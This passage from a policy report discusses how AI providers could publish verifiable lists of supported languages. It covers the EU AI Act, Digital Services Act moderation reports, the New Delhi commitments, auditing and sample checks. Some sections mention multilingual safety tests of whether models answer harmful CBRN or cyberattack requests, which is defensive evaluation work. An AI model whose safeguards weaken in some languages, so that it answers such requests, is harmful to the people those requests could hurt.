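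The Index does better on versions. All 13 companies publish a change log, but Wan and colleagues found that six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, don't explain how they number and retire versions. Another indicator covers whether a company discloses how much it compresses the model it serves to customers. A new indicator could build on these by requiring a list of supported languages for each version and a record of changes to that list. The 2025 edition introduced 55 completely new indicators, so adding another would be easy.

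An indicator might also lead companies to disclose more. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 19 indicators, which raised their total scores by nearly ten points. But only seven companies submitted their own reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Cohere, whose researchers have repeatedly called for better reporting on languages, declined to take part.

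Companies can also stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A company could likewise stop publishing a voluntary list of supported languages.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must also keep technical documentation, for which the EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers a Model Documentation Form. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms.

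| Document | What it covers on language | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Languages in the training data, especially the EU's official ones | Everyone | Mandatory for new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| Model Documentation Form | Language as one characteristic of the data | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Voluntary form for meeting a legal duty |
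| Platform transparency report | Moderation staff and accuracy in official EU languages | Everyone | Mandatory for the largest platforms |

A provider has to describe "the languages covered by the training data" in the summary, where applicable. The field covers speech and video as well as text. Providers don't have to give each language's share, and the Commission sets no minimum level of detail. A phrase such as "more than 100 languages, including all official EU languages" might be enough.

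One stated purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, so that they can respect linguistic and cultural diversity. A company planning a Maltese service could learn from the summary whether the model was trained on any Maltese, but not whether it writes Maltese well.

The version rules are close to what a list of supported languages needs. The provider must name the model versions that a summary covers and link to earlier versions of the summary. If it trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. It must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model.

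These rules track changes in data, but a model's language abilities can change without new data. A large and a small model trained on the same text could share one summary, even if only the large one wrote good Yoruba. Compressing a model adds no data, so the provider wouldn't need to update the summary even if compression made the model's Swahili much worse.

A company that modifies another company's model so heavily that it legally becomes the provider of a new model only has to describe the data it added. A reader who wanted to know all the training languages would have to read both companies' summaries.

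The Model Documentation Form contains more technical detail, but most of it isn't public. Providers must give some of the information to companies that build on the model and keep the rest for the authorities. The entry on the languages in the data is in the part for the authorities, so a deployer has no right to see it. The form also records whether a model accepts and produces text, images or sound, but has no field for the languages the model accepts and produces.

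The AI Act itself gives deployers a stronger argument for a support list. Article 53 requires providers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". A model that often switches to Spanish when it should write Asturian plainly has a limitation, so the Commission could ask for language results under the existing law. Many free and open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform these companies, but their providers must still publish a training summary.

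### Training languages are not supported languages

Providers already have to list languages in the training summary, so they might reuse that list as a support list. For Llama 4, this would increase the number of languages listed as supported from 12 to 200, with no evidence that the model works in the additional 188.

The training summary could still help outsiders check a support list. If a provider claimed to support Faroese but didn't list it among the training languages, a buyer would have good reason to ask for the test results. The model might have learned some Faroese by accident or through its similarity to Icelandic, but the provider should be able to show that the model works in Faroese.

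Kanepajs and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in 2024, which was for the EU to require assessments of models' multilingual capabilities and of how well their safeguards hold in other languages. Providers would have to test how a model behaves in a language as well as describe its data, and the tests would produce much of the evidence for a support list. The Commission's 2025 template doesn't include such a test.

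### What platforms reveal about their languages

The closest existing rule to disclosure by language is in the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 15 requires platforms to report on their automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report the accuracy figures for each official EU language every six months, along with the number of people who moderate posts in each language and their qualifications.

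The first reports showed how unevenly a company can spread its moderators across languages. X, formerly Twitter, reported in autumn 2023 that it had 2,294 moderators for the EU. It listed all of them under English, but only 81 under German and one under Dutch.

The next report was even more useful, because comparing it with the previous one revealed cuts that a single report would not have shown. X had reduced its moderation team by almost 20% and the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven. The Commission cited both changes in May 2024 when it demanded more information from the company. This is the best practical evidence that a public record that keeps its earlier versions can help a regulator notice when a company reduces its support for a language.

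A count of moderators doesn't show how well they work, and one person may be counted under several languages. Early reports also used different formats and measures of accuracy, which made the companies hard to compare. The Commission responded with a standard template, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. AI providers could avoid the same problem by agreeing on the test and the scoring before they publish their language lists.

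A rule limited to official EU languages would also miss many people whom a support list should help. Catalan, which has millions of speakers, and Asturian aren't official EU languages, and neither are Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish, which many EU residents speak. If lawmakers copied the rule for AI models, they should at least require providers to report on any other language they advertise.

### The New Delhi commitments

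The main voluntary commitment on languages is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", one of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments that India's technology minister announced at an international summit on 19 February 2026. The other is to publish anonymised information about how people use AI.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the Indian government's description of the second commitment, under which companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing models in under-represented languages and cultures. The description allows flexibility in tools and methods, and mentions no minimum number of languages, required score or list of supported languages.

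The flexibility suits tests that must cover very different languages, but two companies could both keep the commitment and publish results that can't be compared. Bhatia and colleagues describe the commitment as a clear, though non-binding, requirement to carry out multilingual evaluations. The government's description doesn't support so strong a reading, since a company could help build a Hindi test without publishing its own model's score.

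The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same participants except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes Alibaba, Mistral or xAI.

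Follow-up is weaker for the language tests than for the usage findings. The Asia Group says companies are to publish their usage findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of G7 talks. The non-profit Partnership on AI promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track whether companies and governments keep their summit commitments, including those from Delhi.

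The two commitments would be more useful together. If companies broke down their usage figures by language, outsiders could see which widely used languages had no test results. Otherwise, as Bhatia and colleagues warn, the commitment on languages could become a box-checking exercise.

### An industry view of reporting

Some of the same companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In July 2026 it published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, with advice on multilingual tests of whether models would help people build dangerous weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The forum recommends reporting results separately by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script, instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends reporting how often human raters disagreed.

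This advice would also suit ordinary quality tests, and by this standard Meta's single MGSM average would not be enough. The Forum also wants common disclosure rules, under which companies would publish their methods and overall results but keep sensitive questions private. Providers could do the same in the safety field of a language entry, for example by reporting how often the model answered harmful requests in Zulu without publishing the requests.

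### Who would check the list?

Regulators have the most power to check a list of supported languages, but they currently check mostly documents. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can verify that a provider filled in the training summary correctly, order corrections and, since August 2026, seek fines. But a correct summary of the training data doesn't show that the model works in Maltese, so the AI Office would need speakers and test questions to check a list of supported languages.

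Governments can organise such tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. The group translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards. In several languages, automated scores differed substantially from human experts' judgments, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on another language model alone to check the list.

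Independent auditors could also check language disclosures. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies in the United States signed a voluntary safety plan in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The companies could let those auditors check a few language entries too, although speakers of the languages would have to do the reading.

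Buyers need accurate lists and can test a model on their own work. A hospital that needs Somali could require a language entry for Somali in the contract and have its interpreters check 100 typical answers before signing. Large public buyers could do a lot of good this way, because a provider that tests Somali for one hospital can publish the results for everyone. But few such buyers will ask for a language if its speakers have little money or no public institutions use it.

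Academic and community testers could cover some of those languages. Bhatia and colleagues cite Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with community health workers in India. The health workers knew which terms people used and how long an answer should be. Outside testers need protection, because a company can threaten legal action against people who test its models without permission. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. They note that companies that run their own access programmes for researchers choose who evaluates them.

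### Checking a sample

An outside tester can check a sample of the provider's work instead of repeating all of it. Suppose a provider lists 200 languages and a tester picks 20 at random. Having two speakers check 100 answers in each would cost about $10,000, at the reading speed and pay assumed earlier for full entries.

If a share d of the entries is wrong and the tester checks k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong entry is about:

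1 − (1 − d)^k

A tester who checks 20 entries has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if one entry in ten is wrong, but only a 33% chance if one in 50 is. A small sample is therefore likely to expose a careless provider but could easily miss a few isolated mistakes. The tester should choose the languages after the provider publishes the list, so that the provider can't prepare only those.

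The tester also has to allow for chance. Suppose a language is on the list because the model got 88 out of 100 questions right, just enough to pass a floor of 80% under the Wilson rule. If the model then scores 79 on an outside test of the same length, that doesn't show that the listing was wrong. Under the same rule, applied in the other direction, the tester can be confident that the true rate is below 80% only if the score is 72 or lower. If the score is from 73 to 87, it would be better to test with more questions than to claim that the listing is wrong.

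### What happens when an entry is wrong

The provider should first tell the people who rely on the entry. It can notify deployers and record the outside result next to its own. If the failure is serious, the model's behaviour should change too, because a correction on a web page won't help a patient who is using the model at that moment.

Legal consequences are less certain. Under the AI Act, a provider that doesn't publish a proper training summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that gave a false account of its training languages could therefore be fined, but one that described its data accurately and exaggerated how well its model handles Maltese wouldn't break that rule. A deployer might instead rely on its contract, and a consumer on laws against misleading advertising. Both would find it easier to complain about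 a specific claim such as "got 88 of 100 Maltese instructions right", which is much easier to disprove than "supports over 100 languages".

Providers that publish more evidence about their language support give critics more to check, so they have an incentive to disclose less. If regulators punished every mistake heavily, cautious providers would remove languages with few speakers from their lists, and those speakers would lose a tool because of a rule meant to protect them.

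A fairer system would not penalize a provider for an honest mistake if it ran a proper test, published it and corrected the entry when someone found a problem. It would heavily penalize a provider that invented a result, hid a failed test or kept advertising a language after learning that the model was unsafe in it. It would also require evidence for vague claims of language support, so that a provider couldn't avoid scrutiny by publishing less.
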